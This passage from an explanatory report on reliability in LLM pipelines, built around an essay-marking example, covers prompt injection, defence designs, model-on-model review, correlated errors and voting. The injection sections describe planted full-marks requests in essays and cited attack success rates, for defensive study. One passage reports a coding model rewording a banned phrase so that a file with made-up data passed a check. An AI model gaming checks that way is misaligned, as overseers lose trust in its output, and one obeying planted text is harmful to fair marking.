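Developers cannot avoid new versions for long, because providers retire old ones. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied changes to open-source programs whose model had been or was about to be shut down. An estimated 82% of the moves away from retired models came after the shutdown date. Only 8% of the changes modified a prompt, and 4.5% of their descriptions mentioned an evaluation or regression tests. Some developers may have tested without saying so, but most seem to have replaced the model's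 name without testing or revising their prompts.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a frozen set of tests and running it whenever the model, a prompt, the search method or the document collection changes. The wording of the output may change, but it must still follow the same rules. For the essay pipeline, the set could be a few hundred essays that people have marked, along with every stage's output from the last accepted version. The developer would then compare the average mark between versions, as well as each essay's mark and its route through the states.

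## When passed-on text is read as instructions

The prompt for MATCH contains the developer's instructions, the mark scheme and a student's essay in one stream of tokens. The developer can put delimiters around the essay and tell the model that everything between them is material to mark. But the delimiters are tokens too, and nothing guarantees the model will treat the text inside them differently. If a sentence in the essay is worded as an instruction, the model may follow it. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. It can happen by accident, for example when an essay about chatbots quotes a prompt.

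### From the essay to SCORE

A student might end an essay with a remark asking the marker for full marks. A human marker would ignore it or report it. In the pipeline, EXTRACT might follow it and list points that the student never made. Or EXTRACT might work as intended, listing every point with the student's own words beside it, and include the remark in the list. The gate that searches the essay for each quotation lets the remark through, because it is in the essay. SCORE then receives a request for full marks in a list from another stage, with little to show that a student wrote the request.

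The quotation field protects against lost detail, but it also carries planted text from stage to stage without changing a word.

Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*. They added one sentence to the end of each of 100 Estonian school essays and had GPT-4.1 mark them with a prompt that had no protection. Marks rose by an average of 6.43 points out of 27, and every essay gained at least 2 points. Marking each of the nine criteria in a separate call didn't help, because every call included the whole essay.

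Checking a stage's output against its source doesn't help much either. *Text2NGAC* (Habib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that turns written rules about who may see which records into a form that software can enforce. Its verifier caught 99.7% of 918 errors deliberately added to the finished rules. But the verifier compares those rules with the original text, so a permission planted in that text would probably look legitimate. Habib and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier's guarantees do not cover text written to deceive the system.

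### Warnings and filters

The easiest defence to add is a warning in the prompt. Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, tested attacks on five models that graded answers to 30 questions. The planted text was the same for every question, as it would be for a student who had not seen the exam. On average it raised the mark in 56.9% of attempts, but any rise counted, so ordinary variation between runs may explain some of the rises.

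With a warning, the rate fell for most attacks but stayed above 30% for most of the models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, with rates of 3% to 4% for two kinds of attack but 40% for a third. The warning changed the marks of honest answers by less than 1%, so it is worth including. It probably belongs before the essay. In one small model, a warning there reduced the weight given to the planted text by 54.5%, compared with about 30% for warnings after the essay.

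A separate model that looks for planted text worked better. With the best such model, attacks succeeded between 0.5% and 23% of the time, depending on the grader and the attack. These figures assume that someone can restore the honest mark whenever the model flags planted text.

Results like these cover only the attacks that the researchers tried. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, cites work by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers got past twelve defences by adapting to each one. The reported attack success rates for most of the twelve had been near zero.

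### Four designs that limit the damage

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, assume that a model may obey whatever it reads. They therefore design the system so that a model that has read untrusted text cannot trigger any harmful action. In one example, a user tells an assistant to send today's schedule to the user's boss. Other people can create events in the calendar, so it may contain planted instructions.

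The assistant can settle its plan before it opens the calendar. The model reads only the user's request and writes a list of tool calls, here one to read the calendar and one to email the boss. Text planted in the calendar cannot add a call, such as an email to a stranger, but it can change what the boss's email says. If the plan also took the address from the calendar, the planted text could change that too. *CapLite* (2026), a defence for agents that run on small models, prevents this by checking such values against the user's request. Without this check, the agents completed 5.6 percentage points more of their tasks when nobody was attacking, but 106 of 7,432 attacks succeeded.

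A fixed plan also prevents the assistant from adapting when the calendar contains something unexpected. Letting the model revise the plan after reading the calendar removes the protection.

A stricter design separates a *privileged* model from a *quarantined* one. The privileged model reads the user's request and can use tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text and has no tools. When it finds, say, an email address in a document, ordinary code stores the address in a variable. The privileged model handles only the variable's name, and the code fills in the address when it sends the email. Planted text therefore never reaches a model that can use tools, though it can still make the quarantined model return the wrong address. This design cannot handle a request such as "do what this document asks", because the steps are in the text that the privileged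 model must not read. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) says the design has no solution for such tasks.

The plan can also be a program. The privileged model reads the request and writes code that calls the tools and passes untrusted text to quarantined models. For the schedule, the program needs only three lines, which read the calendar, have a model format it, and send the result. A program can express more than a list of calls can, and software can track where each value in it came from. As before, planted text cannot add a step but can alter the email. However, the model writes the program without seeing any results, so an assistant that queries a database this way, for example, cannot check whether the results answer the question.

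Only the last of the four designs deals with text planted in the user's own message. For example, a customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and try to talk it into a large discount. The model turns the message into a database query, and the system deletes the message before a model writes the reply from the query's results. The message can affect the query but not the wording of the reply, and the reply cannot respond to anything the query left out.

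Deleting the message isn't enough if a summary of it remains. In another of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' examples, a chatbot summarises a patient's symptoms, gets a diagnosis from a doctor or a database, and explains it to the patient. If the summary is free text, it can still contain a planted instruction after the patient's message is deleted. The developer can delete the summary as well, or restrict it to fixed fields with no room for a sentence.

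### What separating the models guarantees

Dongol analysed the privileged and quarantined models mathematically, and a proof-checking program verified every proof. In the analysis, the plan is a fixed list of commands, each of which reads something, puts a question to the quarantined model, calls a tool, or branches. Without an attack, the quarantined model answers *q*(*a*), where *a* is the material that goes with the question. The only difference under attack is that it answers *q′*(*a*), where the attacker can choose any function *q′*.

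The attacker can therefore change only answers. The system will never make a call that is not in the plan, whatever the quarantined model outputs. But the plan uses a wrong answer *q′*(*a*) exactly as it would have used the right one, *q*(*a*).

Whether private information can escape is a separate question. A useful assistant reveals some things on purpose, such as when its user is free to meet, so Dongol compares the attacked system with one that runs the same plan but never obeys planted text. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be two possible values of the user's private data. The system is *relatively secure* if, for every such pair,

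attacked system reveals whether the data is σ₁ or σ₂ ⟹ honest system can reveal it too.

"Can" means that some message from the attacker would make the honest system reveal the difference. Dongol applied this test to three versions of the two-model design. In each, the plan is to read the user's private notes and an email from the attacker, and ask the quarantined model a question about both.

| Version | What happens to the answer | Verdict |
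|---|---|---|
| No labels | The plan sends it to the attacker as a reply | Leaks, because the answer can quote the notes |
| Labels | Code labels anything computed from the notes as private and refuses to send it | Secure, whatever the quarantined model answers |
| Labels and a branch | The plan sends 1 or 0, depending on the answer | Leaks, because the choice depends on the answer |

The labels in the second version make it secure, but the system also refuses honest replies because every reply is computed partly from the notes. It stops being secure if the attacker can see the contents of refused messages, for example in an error report.

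In the third version, the labels let both 1 and 0 through because they are harmless constants. But planted text can make the quarantined model give one answer if the notes contain a certain fact and another if they don't. The plan takes a different branch for each answer, so the attacker learns the fact from the number that arrives. A stricter kind of label, which also tracks the conditions behind each choice, is meant to prevent this leak, but Dongol did not analyse it.

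The analysis covers only leaks, not attacks that make the system do the wrong thing without revealing anything. A system rated "secure" could therefore still give an essay the wrong mark. The analysis also leaves out agents whose model chooses every call.

### Transitions and planted text

A transition table that a developer wrote in advance is a plan with branches, and it gives the same kind of protection. Planted text in an essay can influence the output of CHECK, but that output can only lead to a state that the table lists. The planted text cannot make the pipeline email the mark scheme to someone, because no state does that. The developer can strengthen this protection by limiting the tools available in each state. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) gives the example of a plan that calculates a total and then emails it. During the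 calculation, the model should have a calculator and no way to send email.

The protection weakens when the next state depends on free text. If a model reads the whole history and picks the next stage, as StateFlow permits, it also reads the essay, and a sentence planted there can steer it toward a particular stage. If code searches CHECK's reply for the word "accept", a reply that quotes the word from the essay can trigger the transition by accident. The pipeline is safer if the code reads only one field with a few permitted values.

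An orchestrator has the same problem if it reads its workers' reports in prose. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing the security of groups of agents, includes a defence in which a quarantined model summarises untrusted text for a privileged one, with instructions to leave out anything that looks like a prompt. The privileged model still reads prose from a model that may be compromised, so the protection depends on the quarantined model following its instructions, which an attack tries to prevent.

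Dongol describes an assistant that loops through emails in a single conversation and regains permission to send messages at the start of each round. An instruction planted in the first email is still in the conversation during the second round, when the model can act on it. Starting a new conversation each round prevents this, as long as nothing copies the old text back in. A pipeline that marks essays should likewise start a new conversation for each one, or an essay could affect the next student's mark.

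### A safer essay pipeline

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a system that ranks job applicants, which is the closest of their examples to essay marking. A separate model call reads each résumé and fills in fixed fields or gives a score, and a later step compares only those results. An applicant can raise their own ranking by planting a sentence in their résumé, but cannot use it to make the model reject other applicants.

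In the essay pipeline, MATCH could read the essay and return, for each criterion, only "met" or "not met" and the number of the sentence that supports it. Code would add up the marks and look up the sentences for any human reviewer, so SCORE would never see the student's words. If SCORE awards marks by judgement instead of addition, it may do worse without the text. Bu and colleagues found that later stages often recovered lost accuracy when they could see the original problem again. The developer has to weigh the possible loss of accuracy against the risk of planted text.

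Either way, MATCH still has to read the essay, and a planted sentence could make it return "met" for every criterion. The result would be in the right form, every transition would be legitimate, and the student would get full marks. The four designs stop unplanned actions, but a student can cheat without causing one, so the designs are less useful here than for an assistant that can send email.

The exam board therefore needs a check that does not depend on a model reading the essay. Karjus and colleagues suggest that one person and one machine mark each essay, with a human moderator to settle large differences. This takes about half as much marking time as the current system for Estonia's upper secondary exam, in which two people mark every essay.

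## Using one model to review another's work

A second human marker for every essay is expensive, so a developer may have a model review the marks instead, as CHECK does in the essay pipeline. The review helps if it finds mistakes that the first model can fix, but it does harm if its objections lead the first model to abandon a correct answer.

The simplest review loop has a solver and a reviewer:

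1. The solver writes an answer.
2. The reviewer reads the task and the answer, without knowing the correct answer. It accepts the answer or rejects it with a written critique.
3. An accepted answer is final. After a rejection, the solver gets its own answer and the critique and writes one revision, which becomes the final answer.

Four measures describe how well review works. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer rejects, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of right answers that it rejects. A *repair* is a revision that turns a wrong answer into a right one, and *damage* is a revision that turns a right answer into a wrong one. Many rejections lead to neither, because the solver repeats its answer or replaces one wrong answer with another.

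### Three reviewers and 100 maths problems

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, ran this loop on 100 olympiad maths problems whose numerical answers a program could mark. The solver was always Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small Google model. It answered each problem once, and every reviewer saw the same 100 answers, 52 right and 48 wrong.

One reviewer was a second call to the solver's own model (self-review). Another was gpt-oss-20b, a mid-sized open model from OpenAI. The weakest was Llama 3.1 8B, which could solve almost none of the problems itself. The table shows the results of each reviewer's verdicts.

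| | No review | Self-review | gpt-oss-20b | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers at the end | 52 | 58 | 64 | 52 |
| Wrong answers rejected, out of 48 | | 41 | 27 | 2 |
| Right answers rejected, out of 52 | | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Repairs | | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Damage | | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One wrong answer replaced by another | | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| Answer unchanged after a rejection | | 24 | 4 | 2 |
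| Tokens per problem | 668 | 2,207 | 3,511 | 1,353 |

Self-review detected the most wrong answers, 85%, but it also rejected 35% of the right ones. gpt-oss-20b detected only 56% of the wrong answers but rejected only one right answer. Its 12-point gain is statistically significant, while self-review's 6-point gain is not. Using Llama as the reviewer doubled the cost and changed nothing. In one case, Llama restated the solver's reasoning in polished language and approved an answer of 6 when the correct answer was 133.

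Tanveer concludes that a reviewer's ability affects which answers it rejects much more clearly than it affects how well the solver then repairs them. The counts only partly support this. Self-review ended with six fewer correct answers than review by gpt-oss-20b. With self-review, the solver turned three more right answers wrong and repaired three fewer wrong ones, even though self-review rejected 14 more wrong answers. The solver fixed 22% of the wrong answers that self-review rejected and 44% of those that gpt-oss-20b rejected, but with numbers this small the difference could be chance.

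If the difference is real, the critiques probably explain it, because the same solver wrote all the revisions. A model that got a problem wrong may be able to flag its answer as doubtful without being able to find the mistake. gpt-oss-20b also seems to have used more tokens on each review, since it added nearly twice as many tokens per problem as self-review did, even though it triggered half as many revisions.

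### Why the harm stayed hidden

Self-review rejected 18 right answers but damaged only three of them, because the solver repeated its answer in the other 15 cases. If the solver had changed its answer every time, it would have finished with 43 right answers, nine fewer than with no review.

Tanveer stresses that the three right answers the solver changed all became wrong. Each problem has only one correct number, so any change to a right answer makes it wrong. The 18 false rejections are better evidence of how poor the reviews were. One of the three changed answers was to a geometry problem in which the solver had correctly counted 17 circles. The reviewer argued from a theorem about triangles that there must be fewer, and the solver changed its answer to 7.

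A developer who records only final accuracy, or only the damage, would miss this problem. It could appear later, when a new solver model follows critiques more readily or someone adds "address every objection" to the solver's prompt.

It could also appear when the solver gets better. If *R* of the first answers are right and *W* are wrong, the number of right answers after review is

*R* + *W* × (repairs per wrong answer) − *R* × (damage per right answer).

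Self-review repaired 9 of 48 wrong answers (18.8%) and damaged 3 of 52 right ones (5.8%). If these rates stayed the same but the solver started with 90 right answers out of 100, review would repair about two answers and damage about five. At these rates, self-review stops helping once the solver is right about 76% of the time. The rates would surely change with a different solver, but a better solver always leaves the reviewer fewer mistakes to find and more right answers to damage. If a leading model already marks most essays correctly, a low false rejection rate matters more for CHECK than a high detection rate.

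This changes if rejected work goes to a person instead of back to the solver. Self-review let 7 wrong answers through, while gpt-oss-20b let 21 through. The person would have to check 59 answers with self-review and 28 with gpt-oss-20b, and an exam board might well pay for the extra work. Some of the 21 got through because the program counted a review as an acceptance when it hit the provider's limit on tokens per minute, which happened in about 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews. The essay pipeline's transition table would send those reviews to ERROR.

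The experiment is a pilot with one solver, one set of problems, one reviewer prompt and one round of revision. The six-point difference between self-review and gpt-oss-20b is not statistically significant. To keep within the provider's limit, Tanveer showed the reviewers only the last 2,000 characters of each solution, so some judged an argument without seeing its beginning. The two better reviewers also differ in more than model family, so it is unclear whether gpt-oss-20b did better because it came from another company or because it was better at checking maths.

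### Critiques that change nothing

A correct critique has no effect if the solver ignores it. *Precise but Uncoupled* (Yang, 2026) compared a pipeline of planner, solver and reviewer with a group of models that discussed a shared draft. When the pipeline's reviewer warned of an error, it was right 86.1% of the time, compared with 64.4% for warnings in the discussion. The pipeline still did worse, because its correct critiques were much less likely to change the next draft. They arrived in a separate advice field, which the next call could ignore. In the discussion, a critique became part of the draft that the whole group had to approve.

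Even when a model acts on a warning, its new answer is often wrong too. In *Detection Without Correction*, Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026) studied models that debate or correct themselves, using four model families and four sets of maths and science questions. After a model decided that an earlier answer was wrong, its replacement was wrong between 53% and 94% of the time. Tanveer similarly found that after a justified rejection, the final answer was still wrong 78% of the time with self-review and 56% with gpt-oss-20b as the reviewer.

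The developer could force the solver to respond to every objection. That should make it use more of the good critiques, but it would also use more of the bad ones, and self-review in Tanveer's experiment shows how much harm that could do. Forcing a response seems sensible only when the reviewer's rejections are rarely wrong.

### When both models make the same mistake

A reviewer is unlikely to catch an error that it would make itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models make the same error. (This is a different Kim from the one who ran the experiments on teams.) They compared the answers that 71 models gave to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and that 349 models gave to 12,032 questions on another.

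On the first leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options. On the second, where most questions have ten options, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with about 13% for random choice.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by about 2 points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. On the second, a shared architecture added about 8 points. More accurate models also shared wrong answers more often, even after the analysis allowed for the company. On the first leaderboard, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average did so about 13 points more often than an average pair. Some of this agreement may be harmless, because the questions that strong models still get "wrong" probably include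 some with a faulty answer key, where the models agree because they are right.

Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Models weaker than the judge got inflated scores, because the judge accepted mistakes that it shared. Stronger models got deflated scores, because the judge marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. Similarly, a weak reviewer will tend to object to a strong solver's correct answers on questions the reviewer would get wrong. However, this judge only compared answers, and a reviewer that reads the solver's working might revise its judgment.

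### Judges built in different ways

A reviewer with a different design might make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this with Jev, from TypeSafe, and Decider, from Perplexity. Both are *decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. They compared each with language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on 5,003 verdicts that people had also given, on material such as chemistry answers, essays and chatbot replies.

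They then collected 84 of the verdicts that Jev got wrong with the most confidence. The language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time. If the errors had been independent, the models would have done so about 50% of the time, after allowing for each judge's general leanings. For Decider the figures were 86.5% and about 48%. More expensive models from the same three companies also repeated most of the errors.

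"Wrong" here means different from the human verdict, but the humans themselves were split on 62 of the 72 confident errors that came from material with several human raters. Many of these shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings of an unclear case, so the 96% probably overstates how often the judges share a real mistake.

The results for essays by learners of English are more worrying for a marking pipeline. Human raters gave one of the top two levels 36.3% of the time, while Jev and the three language models did so at most 4.2% of the time. If SCORE and CHECK are both this severe, CHECK will approve marks that are too low, and the agreement between them will look reassuring. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions that the written criteria left out. If so, showing the models sample essays at each level might help more than adding another model, but nobody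 has tested this on these essays.

Shared errors also limit a common way of combining judges, in which a cheap judge decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to an expensive one. On most of the material, using Jev as the cheap judge saved over half the cost of the best language model. But the combination never beat the best single judge by more than 2.7 points, even when the researchers chose the confidence threshold with hindsight. Jev's high-confidence errors stayed in the result, and the expensive judge would have made most of them too.

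### How much a different model family helps

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use the term *false agreement* for two models accepting the same false claim. If the models accept false claims at rates *p₁* and *p₂*, the rate of false agreement is

FA = *p₁p₂* + ρ × √(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)) × √(*p₂*(1 − *p₂*)),

where ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap that would occur by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from making similar mistakes.

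Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were unrelated, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. Gorbett and colleagues, using one method of reading the models' verdicts, found an average correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. At those correlations, both models would accept 9.8% and 8.2% of false claims, respectively, so using models from different families helps a little. Replacing one model with another from the same family that accepts only 10% of false claims would help more, lowering the rate to 6.3% if the correlation stayed at 0.36.

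Across 15 open models, the false agreement rate was 9.8% for pairs from the same family and 8.9% for pairs from different families. With another method of reading the verdicts, the rates were 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would do better to measure the actual pair than to pick a reviewer by its maker.

This is consistent with Tanveer's result. gpt-oss-20b accepted more of the solver's wrong answers than self-review did, so it was the worse reviewer by that measure. It did better overall because it almost never rejected a right answer and its critiques led to more repairs.

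### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to measure some of it without knowing this. They gave both models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so if both models accept both claims, they share an error. A program can count these cases without checking the arithmetic.

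Counting contradictions gives only a minimum for the number of errors the models share. In an example from the paper, two models judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10 they also accept the true claim, so the contradiction reveals the error. In the other 4 they reject the true claim, and their answers are as consistent as correct ones would be, so no check for contradictions can find these errors.

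On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of what two models agreed on was false. Contradictions alone could prove that at least 2% to 11% of it was false. The models answered yes or no without reasoning, so a modern reviewer that reasons before answering would probably do better.

The researchers also trained a classifier to detect the suspicious agreements from the models' internal states. It worked well on the kind of data it was trained on and much less well on new kinds. Using two models' internal states worked no better than using the better model's alone, and a classifier trained simply to tell true claims from false ones did best. Developers who use a model through a company's servers usually cannot see its internal states in any case.

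The contradiction test needs no such access, so it would work in the essay pipeline. A program could ask MATCH and CHECK, in separate calls, whether paragraph 3 meets a criterion and whether it fails to. If both models say yes to both questions, the essay should go to a person. The guarantee fails if the mark scheme allows a criterion to be half met, because then neither claim is clearly true.

### Tests written in code

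A program that runs a test or adds up marks can also be wrong, but its errors do not come from the text used to train language models, and a fluent argument cannot change its result. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (Zhou, 2026) describes a system that uses both automatic checks and review by a model. Its agents analyse data from an X-ray telescope and write new analysis programs as they need them. Each new program has to pass automatic checks that run its tests twice, confirm that the numbers it returns match the recorded output, and look for 35 phrases that often accompany invented results. A language model then reviews the program, and this model comes from a different company than the model that wrote it.

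Zhou planted 65 defects in the programs and also submitted 69 sound changes. The automatic checks ran first, so the reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, received only what passed them.

| What Zhou submitted | Number | Rejected by the automatic checks | Rejected by the reviewer | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented values | 14 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Wrong result that a test exposes | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong result that the tests miss | 15 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
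| Tests that check nothing | 9 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Other defects | 23 | 4 | 19 | 0 |
| Sound changes | 69 | 0 | 40 | 29 |

The automatic checks caught only 18 of the 65 defects, because a test finds only the errors its author thought to test for. Zhou planted some defects twice, such as a confusion of degrees with radians. The checks caught that one only when the program came with a test that exposed it. The reviewer caught nearly all the remaining defects, but it also rejected 58% of the sound changes.

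The reviewer did poorly on the 69 sound changes, but according to Zhou, most of its objections to them identified real weaknesses, usually in the tests. The gate had a clean record on the same changes but was less reliable in ordinary use. Over 252 sessions of writing programs, it rejected 68 of 386 submissions, 52 of them for a banned phrase, and some of these rejections were false alarms. It once rejected a test file that used the word "synthetic" next to made-up data. The rule was an ordinary program that checked only the wording, so the file passed the gate after the coding model reworded the text. The reviewer also accepted the file, with the made-up data still in it.

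Zhou tried seven other models as the reviewer. The eight models caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that passed the gate and rejected between 0 and 40 of the sound changes. The three GPT models ranked highest on both counts. Zhou chose GPT-5.6 Sol because it caught the most defects, though it also rejected the most sound changes. Each false rejection uses up one of the five attempts the system allows by default. In 3 of 10 trials with Claude Sonnet 5 as the programmer, the reviewer still objected after the fifth attempt, so the pipeline produced no program.

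The system also uses code to check the numbers in its reports. It accepts a number only if a recorded output or the original request contains it, or if the report gives its location in a published paper. Like the search for a student's quotation, this check shows where a number came from but not whether it is the right number.

### Proof checkers

Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, has the strongest kind of check, in which software verifies every step of a proof and rejects the proof if any step is invalid. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days. The proof links about 29,500 smaller theorems, and an error in one could invalidate everything that depends on it. If a language model had reviewed those theorems instead, and one in 10,000 of those it accepted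 had been faulty, the chance that all of them were sound would be about 5%, assuming independent errors.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a second run in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours. The agents started with 60 statements to prove and 47 results from the first proof. Each agent worked on its own copy, checked its proof with Lean, and submitted it to a shared version, where a grader checked it again. An agent could then build on another agent's theorem without reading the proof. This is a large part of why so many agents could work on one argument. Language model reviewers make errors too often for such a long chain to work if it depended on them.

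Lean checks that a proof establishes its statement, but not that the statement means what people think it means. A proof can also add axioms that assume what it is supposed to show. Anthropic confirmed that the first proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. People had to settle what counts as the theorem before a separate program could compare the final statement with the version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs.

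### What this means for CHECK

Ordinary code can check the sums, criteria and quotations in the essay pipeline, but a model or a person must judge whether a student has explained how railways made war harder to avoid.

Before relying on CHECK, a developer should run it on essays whose correct marks are known, including plenty that the pipeline marked correctly, and count both the errors it catches and the correct marks it rejects. The instructions could also require CHECK to name a criterion and quote a sentence with every objection, so that code can discard any objection whose quotation is not in the essay. This would stop some of the made-up justifications that Tanveer found in self-review, but not objections that misread a real sentence. If MATCH rarely fixes a mark after a justified rejection, CHECK should send the essay to a person after the first rejection.

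## Repeating a step and taking a vote

A pipeline can also give the same step to a model several times and accept the most common answer. This works very well when the model's mistakes are random, but it can make the result worse when the model keeps making the same mistake.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER, which cuts a task into the smallest possible steps and gives each one to a separate model call. MAKER sends the same prompt for a step repeatedly, counting each reply as a vote, until one answer has *k* more votes than any other.

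### The size of the lead

Suppose only two answers compete, a correct one with probability *p* per sample and a wrong one with probability 1 − *p*. Any sequence of votes in which the correct answer wins contains *w* votes for the wrong answer and *w* + *k* for the correct one, where *k* is the lead needed to win, so its probability is *p*ʷ⁺ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ʷ. Swapping every vote gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − *p*)ʷ⁺ᵏ × *p*ʷ. The original sequence is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely as the swapped one, whatever *w* is.

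Every win for the correct answer pairs up with a win for the wrong answer in this way, so the same factor separates their total chances of winning. One of them must win eventually, so the two chances add up to 1, and

P(step correct) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

If the steps fail independently, the chance of getting all *s* steps right is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the power *s*. Meyerson and colleagues derive the same two formulas from the gambler's ruin problem, a puzzle about two players who bet until one of them has no money left. The worst case for voting is a step with only two possible answers, because wrong votes are easier to beat when they are spread over several answers.

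Only the size of the lead matters, so a vote of 10 to 7 is as convincing as a vote of 3 to 0. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) applies the same formula to panels of advisers. If each adviser is right 70% of the time, an 8–6 majority is right only 84.5% of the time.

The table shows what the formula gives for a million steps when each sample is right 99% of the time.

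| Lead required (*k*) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Wrong steps expected in a million | Chance of no wrong steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,800 | 102 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 1.03 | 36% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Each extra vote of lead divides the chance of a wrong step by *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 99 here. A lead of five is therefore as safe for 99 million steps as a lead of four is for one million. In general, if δ is the acceptable chance of failure, the required lead is about

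*k* ≈ ln(*s*/δ) / ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)),

which grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

Each vote moves the lead by 2*p* − 1 on average, so a step takes about *k*/(2*p* − 1) calls. At 99% accuracy and a lead of four, that is 4.1 calls per step, or 4.1 million for the whole task. The votes on one step can run in parallel, so the running time grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

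The number of calls needed per step depends far more on the accuracy of each sample than on the number of steps. If each sample is right 60% of the time, a 95% chance of finishing a million steps requires a lead of 42 votes and about 210 calls per step. If there are two competing answers and each sample is right less than half the time, requiring a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

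The formula also explains why MAKER uses such small steps. Votes add up only when the answers match, and at 99% accuracy per step, a call that handled 1,000 steps would get them all right about once in 23,000 attempts.

Using a reliable checker takes less compute than voting. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, prove that on some tasks the logarithmic overhead is unavoidable if the pipeline can only resample the current step and gets no feedback on whether an answer was right. With a perfect checker, the pipeline can retry each step until the checker accepts the answer. If the model is right 99% of the time, this takes about 1.01 calls and 1.01 checks per step on average, however long the task is.

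### The Tower of Hanoi run

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Models that write out the whole solution themselves usually fail beyond five or six disks.

Each call received the rules, the procedure, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The procedure alternates between moving the smallest disk one peg clockwise and making the only legal move that doesn't involve that disk, so the model never had to plan.

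The team first measured several models on a random sample of steps and chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model without a reasoning mode, because it had the lowest projected cost of the commercial models. Its shorter replies were wrong about one time in a thousand. At that rate, the formula requires a lead of three votes for a 95% chance of success, which the team used. MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly, and most steps needed only three votes.

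MAKER also discarded any reply that ran past 750 tokens or had the wrong format, and sampled again. About 10% of the replies longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, but such long replies were so rare that discarding them hardly changed the average error rate. Discarding replies did reduce the number of steps whose first two votes were both wrong. These steps are the most dangerous, because voting can only remove errors that don't repeat. More of them remained when a program repaired badly formatted replies, so in a pipeline that votes, it seems better to discard a malformed reply than to extract an answer from it.

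Some errors repeated. Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting, far more than any other. In the wrong replies that Meyerson and colleagues printed, the model misread which disk was on top of a peg and moved disk 13 instead of disk 2. They found no apparent reason why this step was much harder than its neighbours. The correct answer still won the vote, and its lead kept growing as they drew more samples.

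The puzzle had several properties that most tasks lack. There was already a known procedure for solving it. Each step had one right answer, code could compare answers exactly, and the steps were about equally easy regardless of the number of disks. The team could also measure the error rate in advance, because a program can compute every correct move.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve the whole puzzle, so the run is evidence only about how far voting scales. They also tested multiplication, where each problem again had a single right answer, by having models split the problems into parts and vote on the parts. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem and about 95% of six-digit ones.

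### Steps the model always gets wrong

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tried voting on the Checkers Jumping puzzle. Red checkers start at the left of a row and blue checkers at the right, and the player has to swap them by sliding and jumping. With 13 checkers on each side, this takes only 195 moves. As in the Tower of Hanoi run, the prompt gave the procedure and each call made one move.

The models' error rate was close to zero on most moves but above half on a few. OpenAI's o4-mini had such moves in puzzles with 12 or more checkers per side. The table shows how often each method solved the whole puzzle, with voting continued until one answer led by three votes.

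| Model | Checkers per side | Moves | Voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 143 | 76% | 100% |
| | 12 | 168 | 16% | 56% |
| | 13 | 195 | 0% | 76% |
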